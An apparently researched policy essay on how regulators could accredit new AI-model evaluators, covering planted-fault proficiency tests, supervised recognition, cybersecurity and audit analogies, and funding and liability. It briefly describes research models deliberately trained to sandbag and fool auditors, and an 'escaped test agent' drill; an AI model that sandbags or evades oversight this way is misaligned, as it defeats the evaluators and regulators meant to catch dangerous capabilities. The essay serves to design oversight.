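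Evaluators presumably take more care when an official is in the room, so a witnessed assessment is better evidence of what they can do than of what they usually do. Blind tests would be better evidence of everyday work, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend them where feasible. Houston can hide its tests among real cases because it receives a steady stream of similar ones, mostly from one police force. An evaluator of frontier models sees only a handful of models a year and knows a lot about each, so it would probably recognise a fake. Embedded evaluators may be easier to test blind. A developer could slip an altered version among the many it produces while training a model, although the regulator would have to reveal the test before the evaluator raised the alarm publicly. The regulator could also pose as a client to test evaluators that have many business clients.

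### Fake faults, leaks and examiners

The most serious objection to planted faults is that they may not resemble real ones, and the researchers who make them agree. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a narrow behaviour into a model changes a small, recognisable part of it, which may make the fault easier to find than one that emerged on its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been harder to catch than accidental sandbaggers, because one team trained them to fool the other. So a regulator can't tell whether an evaluator that finds 85% of planted faults would find a higher or lower share of real ones.

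Using some real faults would help. Houston's quality staff make some of their tests from drug evidence that supervisors have analysed and the police were about to destroy. Developers could similarly hand over old versions of models in which they later discovered a problem that they never published. The regulator could also give the same test to established evaluators. If METR found 12 of 20 faults and a new firm found 13, the regulator would have no good reason to recognise METR and reject the new firm for incompetence, however artificial the faults were. I expect established evaluators to resist this, since they have little to gain.

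Tests can also leak, because the specialist evaluators are small and their staff know one another. One talkative participant could spoil a set of models for everyone. ISO/IEC requires test providers to plan how they will prevent participants from colluding or falsifying results, and the safest plan here is to use each set of models once. Sheshadri and colleagues generated their training material largely by automated means and added the faults to an existing open model, so a provider could plausibly make a new set every year. They also released all 56 of their models to the public, so those models are unsuitable for an exam, but newcomers can practise on them.

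Finally, whoever sets the test must also be competent, because the expected answers can be wrong. *EnvOS* (2026) tested a system for evaluating AI agents that operate computers, using planted errors designed by a separate AI agent. The system accepted 12 of 39 errors as clean and rejected three of 16 sound cases, but 19 of the expected answers were in dispute. If a regulator had used this test for accreditation, an applicant who failed would have had good grounds to appeal.

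When nobody knows the right answer, ISO/IEC recognises using a consensus among the participants or a group of expert laboratories instead. This would be a bad idea for AI evaluators, because a newcomer whose unusual method found something the others had missed would get a low mark for it.

AISI is the obvious candidate to set tests in Britain because it has already run one. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that recognises evaluators should not evaluate AI systems itself, to avoid a conflict of interest. AISI could still write and mark the exam while another agency decided whom to recognise, and on what terms. The other people with experience of running such tests work for developers. Anthropic employees took part in all the hidden-fault experiments described above, including AISI's. A developer should not examine the firms that will later assess it, but it could supply a large stock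 of altered models and let the government choose which to use.

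## Provisional, limited and supervised recognition

An evaluator that passes a proficiency test may still perform poorly over several years with paying clients. A regulator can therefore let a newcomer start work under restrictions, monitor its work, and lift the restrictions as evidence comes in. The newcomer then builds the track record that BSA wanted California to require at the start, and officials can check the work while the logs and the people involved are still available.

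### Four limits

A regulator can restrict a newcomer in four ways, and each helps with a different doubt.

| Limit | Example | What the regulator is unsure about | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Status expires after two years unless the regulator renews it | Whether the staff and methods it approved are still good | How good the work was in the meantime |
| Type of work | Tests for biological misuse only | Whether skill in one field carries over to another | Whether the evaluator has enough skill in its own field |
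| Acting alone | An official or an experienced evaluator works alongside | How the newcomer handles secrets, evidence and pressure from clients | How it behaves when nobody is watching |
| Weight of findings | A clean report cannot clear a model by itself | Whether the newcomer's conclusions are right | The same thing, until someone else tests the model too |

An expiry date also shifts the burden of proof to the evaluator, which must show that it still meets the requirements before its status is renewed. If the status were permanent, officials would have to prove that something was wrong to end it, perhaps in court.

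Limiting the weight given to a new evaluator's findings reduces the harm from its mistakes but does little to prevent them. The limit is still useful because a supervisor who uses the same methods as the evaluator will miss the same problems. The limit need not apply to flaws that the developer's engineers can reproduce, so a regulator can save second opinions for reports that find no flaws, which are harder to check.

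Few newcomers need all four limits. An expiry date and a defined field are probably enough for a team that tests only released chatbots, but a team that wants to test whether unreleased models can help with pathogens should start with all four.

### The November 2026 proposal

Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for staged recognition in November 2026. Two of the four researchers work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could itself apply for recognition. The proposal would designate evaluators for defined categories of work, so approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not cover assessing hacking ability. Requirements would depend on the applicant's size. If no single evaluator had all the expertise needed, a consortium could do the work, with one lead organisation accountable for the result.

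A newcomer could join such a consortium as a specialist and learn from the lead, which would have a strong reason to check the newcomer's work. The newcomer could also apply for a time-limited grant to pay for proficiency tests, training or reusable methods. Any grant-funded work of public interest would be open to everyone on equal terms, and the people awarding grants would have no say over designations or contracts.

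An allocation committee, not the companies, would assign evaluators. If several evaluators qualified for a job, the committee would rotate work among them or hold a competition that favoured neither incumbents nor the lowest price. A company could object to an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.

The designating body would then review a random sample of finished assessments, those with the highest stakes, and any that drew credible complaints. Reviewers would accept each assessment, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the body would stop giving the evaluator new assignments and review its designation. Review results would also influence which evaluators got later assignments.

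This last step would let evaluators build a track record, because officials would grade their work and developers could not decide which evaluators got to build one. Rotation only helps evaluators that qualify, though. The committee would also consider "demonstrated competence" in the methods to be used, which an unsympathetic committee could easily read as a demand for past jobs.

The proposal's stages apply mainly to the whole field, with requirements getting stricter as researchers validate better methods. It leaves officials to decide how long a particular newcomer should work under restrictions and how many good reviews it should need before they are lifted.

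### Provisional assessors in defence cybersecurity

The Pentagon tried something similar on a large scale in 2020, when it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, private firms check whether defence contractors protect sensitive information, usually against 110 security requirements. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, though many need only assess themselves.

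The Pentagon's contractor cybersecurity scheme had no trained assessors at the start, so it used provisional ones. PubKGroup's *Pentagon’s Contractor Cybersecurity Program Approaches Testing Phase* reported that the Pentagon expected to have 73 of them ready by Labor Day 2020, and that they would help shape the standard they were applying. Because the assessment method had changed so much since they qualified, the scheme's accreditor, a nonprofit called The Cyber AB, sensibly told them that they would have to take new training and exams within six months of these becoming available.

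The Pentagon next limited how far assessors could act alone. Before its final rules were ready, contractors could volunteer for joint assessments. The first began in August 2022, and the Pentagon planned to convert the results into three-year certificates later, according to Inside Cybersecurity. Schellman, an assessment firm that took part, said the private firm led the assessment and did the testing, while a government team watched, reviewed the results and set the final score. After its early assessments, Schellman reported that responsibilities were still unclear. Progress was slow, with seven assessments completed by March 2023, according to *An FAQ Guide to the CMMC (Pilot) Joint Surveillance Program* by Ariento, another assessment firm.

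The final rules took effect in December 2024 and made provisional status official. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, a firm can start work once the accreditor authorises it and then has 27 months to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard. Before it starts work, a government team must give it the same cybersecurity assessment that it will perform on others. The accreditor also had 24 months to meet its own international standard and could authorise assessors in the meantime.

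So for a time the assessors and the accreditor were both provisional, and the Pentagon had no process of its own for checking whether the accreditor's decisions were sound. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023 and found that the accreditor had not adequately verified that any of them had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. Where firms said these people were employees, the accreditor had accepted a company-format email address as proof. For four firms, it had not checked whether the quality lead was certified.

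The government's own assessors also made mistakes. The Inspector General's auditors watched them assess three candidate firms and concluded that two should have failed because neither met a requirement about disabling unused accounts. The assessors had thought the requirement hardly mattered at one of these firms, which had only two employees. The agency later conceded that this firm should have failed but disputed the finding on the other. The errors may have been minor, but supervisors who apply the rules differently can't supervise newcomers properly.

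The scheme did let small firms in. The Cyber AB (2026) counted more than 110 authorised firms in August 2026, about 80% of them small businesses, and around 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025. A month earlier, however, Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) had reported that the Pentagon would keep self-assessments but would not require certification by outside firms as planned. Contractors had complained about the cost, and more than half of the 1,100 or so who responded to a consultation supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In October a task force outlined steps to fix the scheme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

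The GAO and Inspector General reports are good evidence that provisional status can bring in about a hundred new assessors in a few years, but not that those assessors judged contractors correctly. Neither GAO nor the Inspector General set out to measure whether certified contractors had fewer break-ins.

### Medical devices and company audits

The EU changed how it supervised notified bodies for medical devices after the French company PIP was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body was certifying its quality system. Since 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states have joined the national authority when it assesses a notified body. These experts can compensate for national officials who are too close to a local firm or too inexperienced to judge it.

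After the joint assessments began, some notified bodies lost their status or had to accept a narrower one. The assessments were also slow. A stricter law adopted in 2017 required every body to reapply through this procedure, and only about 20 had been approved when the law took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers could not get appointments, and in 2023 the EU gave them several more years to comply. For AI, joint assessment would suit a group of American states, or the EU, where few national authorities will have anyone who can judge a biology team. Requiring every evaluator to go through it at once would be a mistake.

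The United States relies much more on checks after entry to oversee company auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals. An accountancy firm must register with the board before it audits a listed company, mostly by disclosing information about itself. Inspectors then examine some of the firm's audits, every year if it has more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years otherwise. They have regularly found serious deficiencies in a large share of the audits they inspect, including at the biggest firms, although they tend to select risky audits.

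Kalkar and colleagues modelled their quality reviews partly on the PCAOB's. A small accountancy firm may work for up to three years before its first PCAOB inspection, which may be tolerable if it audits a few small companies. AI evaluators would need an earlier first inspection, because a new evaluator could clear a dozen models in that time, and its methods would be out of date by the time anyone reviewed them.

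### Government institutes in the meantime

Governments could instead keep the most dangerous work for themselves until private evaluators have matured. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

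The study recommends a similar split for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those in which the evaluator can see some or all of a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. The study describes who does the work in each field but does not measure the quality of that work, so it is fairly weak evidence that the split would make AI safer. But the split suits a regulator that knows little about newcomers, since it keeps them away from the tests where a mistake or a leak would do the most damage.

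This approach requires public staff, and Stein and colleagues' rough estimate is that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. In defence cybersecurity, The Cyber AB argues that the Pentagon could never build an inspection force big enough for all its contractors. The Cyber AB would lose its role if the Pentagon did, but it is probably right about a scheme that has to cover thousands of companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the objection is much weaker there. A bigger worry is that one administration can build up a testing institute and the next can cut its budget or change its mission. If no private evaluator had been allowed to do the sensitive work, nobody could take over.

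Private evaluators also need experience to mature. Stein and colleagues suggest that developers share access in stages to build a group of trusted auditors, and that evaluators develop tests on open models and then transfer them to closed ones. An institute could go further and include newcomers in its own evaluations. It would keep responsibility for the result, and the newcomers would get experience that no client would give them.

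### One newcomer, from application to losing its status

Wexcombe is an invented firm of six people. Two are biologists from a government laboratory, two are engineers who used to work for an established evaluator, one handles security and one manages the business. The firm has no clients. It applies to an equally invented regulator to test models for biological misuse, and the regulator uses these rules:

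| Stage | What Wexcombe may do | What its clean reports count for | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, six months | No recognised work | Nothing | It must notice an escaped test agent within an hour, then find at least 17 of 20 planted faults with no more than three false alarms, in two attempts at most |
| Shadowed year, three assessments | Work beside an experienced evaluator | Nothing | It moves on if it misses at most one serious problem, has no security breach and can explain every change to its findings |
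| Two limited years, eight reviewed reports | Lead its own assessments of biological misuse | They need a second evaluator's agreement | One materially deficient report or none brings full status; two bring another limited year; three or more end its recognition |
| Full status, renewable every three years | The same type of work | They count alone | A missed danger leads to a review; a false statement about its work ends its status |

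Wexcombe notices the escaped agent after 35 minutes. It finds only 15 faults in its first proficiency test but 18 in the second, on new models. This is decent evidence of skill, though an evaluator that finds 70% of faults would have about a 20% chance of passing within two attempts. The regulator therefore lets it start work, but only under supervision.

In the shadowed year, Wexcombe's team gets the same access as the lead evaluator and submits its findings before it sees the lead's. In the first assessment it misses a serious problem that the lead found. In the second the two teams agree. In the third it reports a weakness that the lead had missed, and the lead repeats the test and gets the same result. The regulator counts this in Wexcombe's favour, even though the two teams' findings differed.

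Three assessments are too few to measure accuracy. An evaluator that misses a serious problem in 30% of its jobs would have a 78% chance of passing this stage, compared with 97% for one that does so in 10%. The year gives better evidence of conduct. During the third assessment, the developer's lawyers ask both teams to soften a paragraph, and the official can see from the drafts that Wexcombe corrected one factual error and made no other changes.

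For the next two years Wexcombe leads its own assessments, and the regulator reviews eight reports with their logs. Reviewers call one materially deficient because the tests don't support one of its conclusions. Wexcombe redoes the analysis at its own expense and gets full status. An evaluator whose reports are deficient one time in ten would have an 81% chance of getting full status at this point and a 4% chance of losing its recognition. For one whose reports are deficient three times in ten, the chances are 26% and 45%. Eight reviews separate good evaluators from bad ones far better than the shadowed year did, but only because officials can read the logs and judge the work.

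In its first year of full status, Wexcombe clears a model that turns out to give dangerous help when a user spreads a request over several conversations. Two other evaluators had missed the same problem. The regulator reviews the case, decides that the method was at fault, tells all three to change it, and lets Wexcombe keep its status.

A year later, a developer gives the evaluator six days for a job that needs 20. The team has no time for its slowest test, in which novices try to complete planning tasks with the model's help. It copies the results for the previous version of the model into its report and writes that it ran the test on the new one. An official doing a random check notices that the log files are older than the model. The manager argues that the two versions are almost identical, and the results might well have been the same. But a regulator can read only a few of an evaluator's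 reports closely and has to trust the rest, so it withdraws the status. In California, "material misrepresentation" would be a ground for withdrawal.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a company can't get a pass by withholding access. Under that rule, Wexcombe could instead have reported that six days were not enough, and the developer would not have received a clean report.

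### Cost, delay and too few places

The shadowed year is expensive for a firm like Wexcombe. If four people spend 20 working days on each of three assessments, the 240 person-days cost $240,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day, before the firm has earned anything from a recognised assessment. That is little next to the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest, and a donor or a grant could cover it. The grants that Kalkar and colleagues propose pay for tests, methods and training, so officials would have to make clear that shadowing counts as training.

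The experienced evaluator also has to spend time supervising a firm that may later compete with it. The regulator could pay for that time, but the evaluator would still have a reason to judge the newcomer harshly. A government institute has less of a conflict of interest and would be the better supervisor where it has the staff.

Wexcombe needs three and a half years to reach full status if nothing goes wrong, about as long as the three years that a new rating agency must spend finding investors to vouch for it. But Wexcombe can do recognised, paid work after 18 months. A regulator could also shorten the wait for busy evaluators by counting assessments instead of months.

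A shortage of training places may be harder to solve than cost. Kalkar and colleagues put the gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. Six developers at that pace would release about 36 models a year. If every release had room for one newcomer, and each newcomer needed three assessments, 12 newcomers could train each year. If developers admitted newcomers to only a quarter of their releases, three could. Some training can take place on open models or on versions that a developer has retired, but then no developer will dispute the newcomer's findings.

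Supervisors can run short as well. GAO found that in December 2025, 14 prospective assessors of defence contractors were waiting for their government assessment and another 14 had passed but were not yet authorised. The Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Its officials expected to waive the assessment requirement for some contracts, which GAO warned could undermine the scheme if they did it often. A regulator of AI evaluators might be similarly tempted to waive its rule on second opinions. Every clean report from an evaluator with limited recognition takes up another evaluator's time, and if none is free, officials will be under pressure to accept the first report alone. They could reduce this pressure by requiring second opinions only for the most capable models.

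These places will be worth paying for only if they lead to work. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of a February 2026 workshop, reported weak demand for independent assurance and hesitant investors. The companies that trained assessors for the Pentagon had a firm date for mandatory certification, 10 November 2026, but lost it four months beforehand. That will probably make founders and investors in AI evaluation wary when a state offers them a voluntary title.

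### Taking status away

Officials find it easier to refuse an unknown applicant than to remove an evaluator that companies already depend on. In the defence case, the Inspector General recommended that the accreditor check employment records within 30 days and revoke the authorisation of any firm whose assessors it could not confirm. The Pentagon replied that it could not require assessors to be permanent employees. This did not quite address the recommendation, which stayed unresolved. The Pentagon did say that every firm would have to go through authorisation again before assessments began under the final rules.

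Certificates create the same problem for the companies that hold them. The Cyber AB has asked the Pentagon to ensure that the roughly 2,000 certificates keep "meaningful status" under any reformed scheme. That would protect the Cyber AB's own business, but the contractors did pay for those assessments in good faith. Private customers also come to rely on a status that the law no longer requires. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing the certification rules for their suppliers after the pause. The survey came from Redspin, which has its own certified assessors, so its respondents may have been keener on certification than most contractors.

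An AI regulator can make it easier to withdraw recognition by planning for withdrawal before it recognises any evaluator. When Wexcombe loses its status, its clients could have 90 days to get any model that still relies on its reports reassessed, starting with the most capable. Models already in use could stay in use meanwhile unless a check found a danger. The regulator would also need a milder sanction, such as barring an evaluator from new assignments, because officials whose only option is withdrawal will often do nothing.

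A plan of this kind works only if there are enough other evaluators to take over. If Wexcombe were one of only three firms that could test for biological misuse, an official would be tempted to call the copied results a clerical error.

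## Accountability when there is no reputation to lose

Withdrawing recognition is a slow way to punish bad work. Assessors in older professions also have a reason to be careful because they would lose business if they lost their good name, but an evaluator in its first year has little business to lose.

### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would deliver the quality it had promised if no court could force it to. They assumed that if the firm cheated any customer, all customers would learn of it at once and never buy its high-quality product again. Even then, the firm stays honest only if it charges more than its costs and its future profits are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. A firm that just breaks even has no future profits to lose if it is caught.

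Suppose a developer hints that a clean report will bring an evaluator extra work worth $1 million in profit. An established firm earns $2 million a year above its costs. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, that income is worth $20 million today, so giving in pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. A newcomer that earns $200,000 a year has $2 million at stake, so giving in pays if the chance of exposure is below 50%. Delayed exposure makes giving in more profitable, because the evaluator keeps earning until someone finds out.

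| Time until exposure | Chance of exposure needed to keep the established firm honest | Chance needed to keep the newcomer honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| 5 years | 8% | 81% |
| 10 years | 13% | Even certain exposure is not enough |

This leaves out the growth a newcomer may hope for. Vals AI is about two years old, but investors have valued it at $400 million, and a scandal could wipe out much of that. Klein and Leffler also assume that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake, which is probably wrong about many evaluators. METR's staff, for example, could presumably earn more at the companies they examine. But a regulator can't judge motives from an application form, and a small firm with few clients and no investors has little to lose.

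Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how far above cost the price must be to keep a firm from cutting quality. In the simplest version of his model, the price of good work is c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀)). Here c(q) is the cost of good work, c(q₀) is the cost of the worst work the rules allow, and r is the interest rate over the time customers take to notice quality. If a careful assessment costs $1 million, the worst one allowed costs $400,000 and r is 10%, the price has to be $1.06 million. At a lower price, the firm would do better to "milk" its reputation by selling sloppy work at full price and then leaving the market.

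If customers have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing sloppy work, the extra payment rises from $60,000 to $600,000. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where mistakes seldom come to light. A regulator can reduce the payment by raising the minimum standard, so that cheating saves less. If rules on staffing, time and logs raised the cost of the sloppiest permissible assessment to $800,000, the extra payment would fall to $200,000.

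Newcomers in Shapiro's model must at first charge the price of sloppy work, since nobody has a reason to believe that theirs is better. A careful newcomer in this example would lose $600,000 on its first assessment and recover the money later through higher prices. A regulator could spare it that loss by guaranteeing the full fee, but then a fly-by-night firm could collect $1 million, do $400,000 worth of work and disappear. Anyone who guarantees fees to newcomers therefore also needs to check their work.

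### Established firms and the price of leniency

Reputation often fails to discipline even firms that have one. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) summarises the standard theory that auditors and similar "gatekeepers" serve many clients, so the trust of the others should be worth more to them than the gain from covering up for one. It says this incentive can fail when outsiders cannot see the gatekeeper's failure or when one client's fees outweigh the rest. Individuals inside the firm may also benefit from being known as accommodating, especially if they don't expect to be there when the cover-up is discovered.

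Arthur Andersen, one of the best-known accountancy firms in the world, audited Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. Andersen's clients then left, but the risk of losing the firm's reputation had not deterred the people handling the account, and the penalty came too late to help Enron's employees and shareholders.

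Governments may no longer want to impose a penalty that would destroy a big firm. Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that they have chosen not to put large accountancy firms out of business, for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000.

The rating agencies had similar incentives before 2008. If one agency refused to give a package of mortgages the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agency that refused would have lost market share at once, while the punishment for generous ratings was years away and, in Scholl's view, never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that support this. One found that an agency's internal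 monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects the same of licensed AI verifiers. Developers would pick whichever one was quickest and cheapest, and a verifier that went beyond the government's minimum would lose customers. Businesses buying AI models would not necessarily object. People want strict fire codes for a house they are buying, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on others, so a business might take a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

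Supporters of licensing reply that the government would oversee developers and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece, stresses that the government would set the standard and that verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The piece argues that the job should not be left to CAISI because the necessary tests don't exist yet.

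The power to block a release is useful, but it works only after a verifier has reported the danger, and it gives developers another reason to prefer a verifier that won't report it. The bill's rule on revoking licences when verified models fall short is a better answer to Scholl, although that penalty would also come late.

The two sides disagree less about competition than they seem to. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification of catastrophic risks should be mandatory, and accepts that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification of everyday harms. A regulator could therefore choose the evaluators for the most dangerous models itself without giving up much that Fathom wants.

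### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid the auditors, though the written rules were otherwise strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their status. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 ($480) on average, so auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

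Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, which they picked at random, for two years from 2009. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
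- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants in one comparison met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system made these false readings about 80% less likely. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

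Some accredited firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining. The firms' behavior depended on who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked their work, which suggests that a regulator can get careful work from firms whose character it doesn't know.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements alone would do little while a reputation for leniency still won clients, random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the work, and higher pay alone would leave room for bribes. Some false reporting continued despite the changes.

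Pollution measurements are much easier to check than AI evaluations. A technician can take another sample from the same chimney ten days later, but checking a red team that found nothing requires a second red team at least as good. The nearest substitutes for a second team are planting faults for the evaluator to find and reviewing its logs.

A few honest auditors survived in the old market. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 firms that plants had hired to audit them, and 15 of the firms under-reported pollution on average. Firms at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, and their clients received 22% fewer costly penalties. With so few firms, the difference in pay was not statistically significant. Cleaner plants probably paid more for an auditor the regulator trusted. Reputation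 therefore had some value because officials could tell good auditors from bad, but it did not stop most firms from misreporting.

### A pooled fund

Several proposals would apply part of the Gujarat system to AI. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a fund, much as American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to finance the government's review of their products. The fund's administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they reached agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

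Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, but an independent nonprofit would run it. However, companies can stop paying into a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

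Scholl objects that assigning evaluators at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them improve their methods. That is a fair criticism of a pure lottery, but Kalkar and colleagues would let quality reviews influence who gets later work, so evaluators would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. Evaluators would then have a reason to please the fund's officials, who may have their own biases or face political pressure. This is probably less dangerous, since the officials are not selling the model.

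A pooled fund also leaves developers in control of access. Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Evaluators will have that worry whoever pays them, unless the law also entitles them to access.

### Insurance and bonds

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, shares Scholl's worry about verifiers that developers choose and pay, but proposes a different remedy. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay on the institute's website, argues for requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would have to pay the resulting claims from its own capital, whereas a licensed verifier that made the same mistake would, at worst, lose future business.

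The institute's blog, LawAI, explains why insurers often act like private regulators. Reducing risks lets them charge less and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, they gain by preventing accidents. Car insurers, for instance, pay for safety training and use devices that monitor driving. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who have a commercial interest in the idea, gives the example of a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

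An insurer still needs someone to examine the models, and it would be a good client for a new evaluator because it wants accurate reports and has reason to check them. An evaluator that gave it lenient reports would probably not last long.

But insurers may not be ready. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, and so cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Standard forms that let insurers exclude AI from their policies took effect in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. The public also has no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety from one with mediocre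 practices, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Insurers may therefore need evaluators' work before they can set a sensible price.

The insurer's potential loss is also capped. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to care about the worst cases in particular. Catastrophe bonds could raise the cap. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors take on a developer's extreme risks in return for a high yield. This would give investors a reason to demand good evaluations, but an evaluator that misled them would have none of its own money at risk.

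A regulator could instead make the evaluator post a bond, which it would forfeit for serious misconduct. In the earlier example, the newcomer would need an $18 million bond to have as much at stake as the established firm, and few start-ups could raise that. A $2 million bond would still help, since it would halve the chance of exposure needed to keep the newcomer honest, from 50% to 25%. Evaluators should forfeit the bond for false statements and skipped tests, not for missed dangers, because penalizing missed dangers would lead them to warn about everything.

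### Liability and immunity

The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would have shielded verifiers from most lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues note that its only exception was wilful misconduct. The best argument for immunity is that few firms would agree to verify a frontier model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, and small firms would be the first to stay away. But the draft would also have protected an evaluator that cleared a model without reading the logs. That protection would remove one of the few reasons a newcomer with no reputation to lose has to be careful.

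Liability is a weak threat to small firms. If a six-person evaluator has $500,000 in the bank, a claimant who wins $1 billion in court can collect only $500,000. Liability therefore won't have much effect on newcomers unless they are required to carry insurance.

The law also has to decide what an evaluator is liable for. Langenbucher describes a long dispute over whether financial gatekeepers should pay only when they have been negligent or, under strict liability, even when they were careful. She argues against strict liability for AI evaluators because AI law and practice are still changing, and she puts more weight on rules about their independence and governance. The EU has had a compromise since 2013, under which rating agencies are liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, with capped liability and compulsory insurance, an evaluator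 that never read the logs would be liable, but one that missed a danger after a careful search would not.

### Selling advice and publishing results

After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Gujarat's auditors were free to do both, and consulting often paid more. In 2010, 44% of the plants outside the new system hired an environmental consultant, paying about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit.

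A ban on advising the companies they assess is harder on small evaluators, which may need the extra income, and it could stop useful advice. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to recommend corrections. A workable rule would let evaluators put recommendations in their reports but not charge separately for helping to carry them out. They could still sell advice to companies they do not assess, but there are so few frontier AI companies that an evaluator would probably have to choose between assessing and advising.

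Publishing results would help newcomers build a reputation. In Shapiro's model, anything that lets customers notice quality sooner lowers the price premium needed to keep sellers honest. The main objection is that full reports may contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm, and that developers may give less access if they expect everything to be published. Langenbucher suggests publishing an evaluator's methods and standards in aggregate, with only a short certificate or score for each assessment. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the designating body, and publish a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

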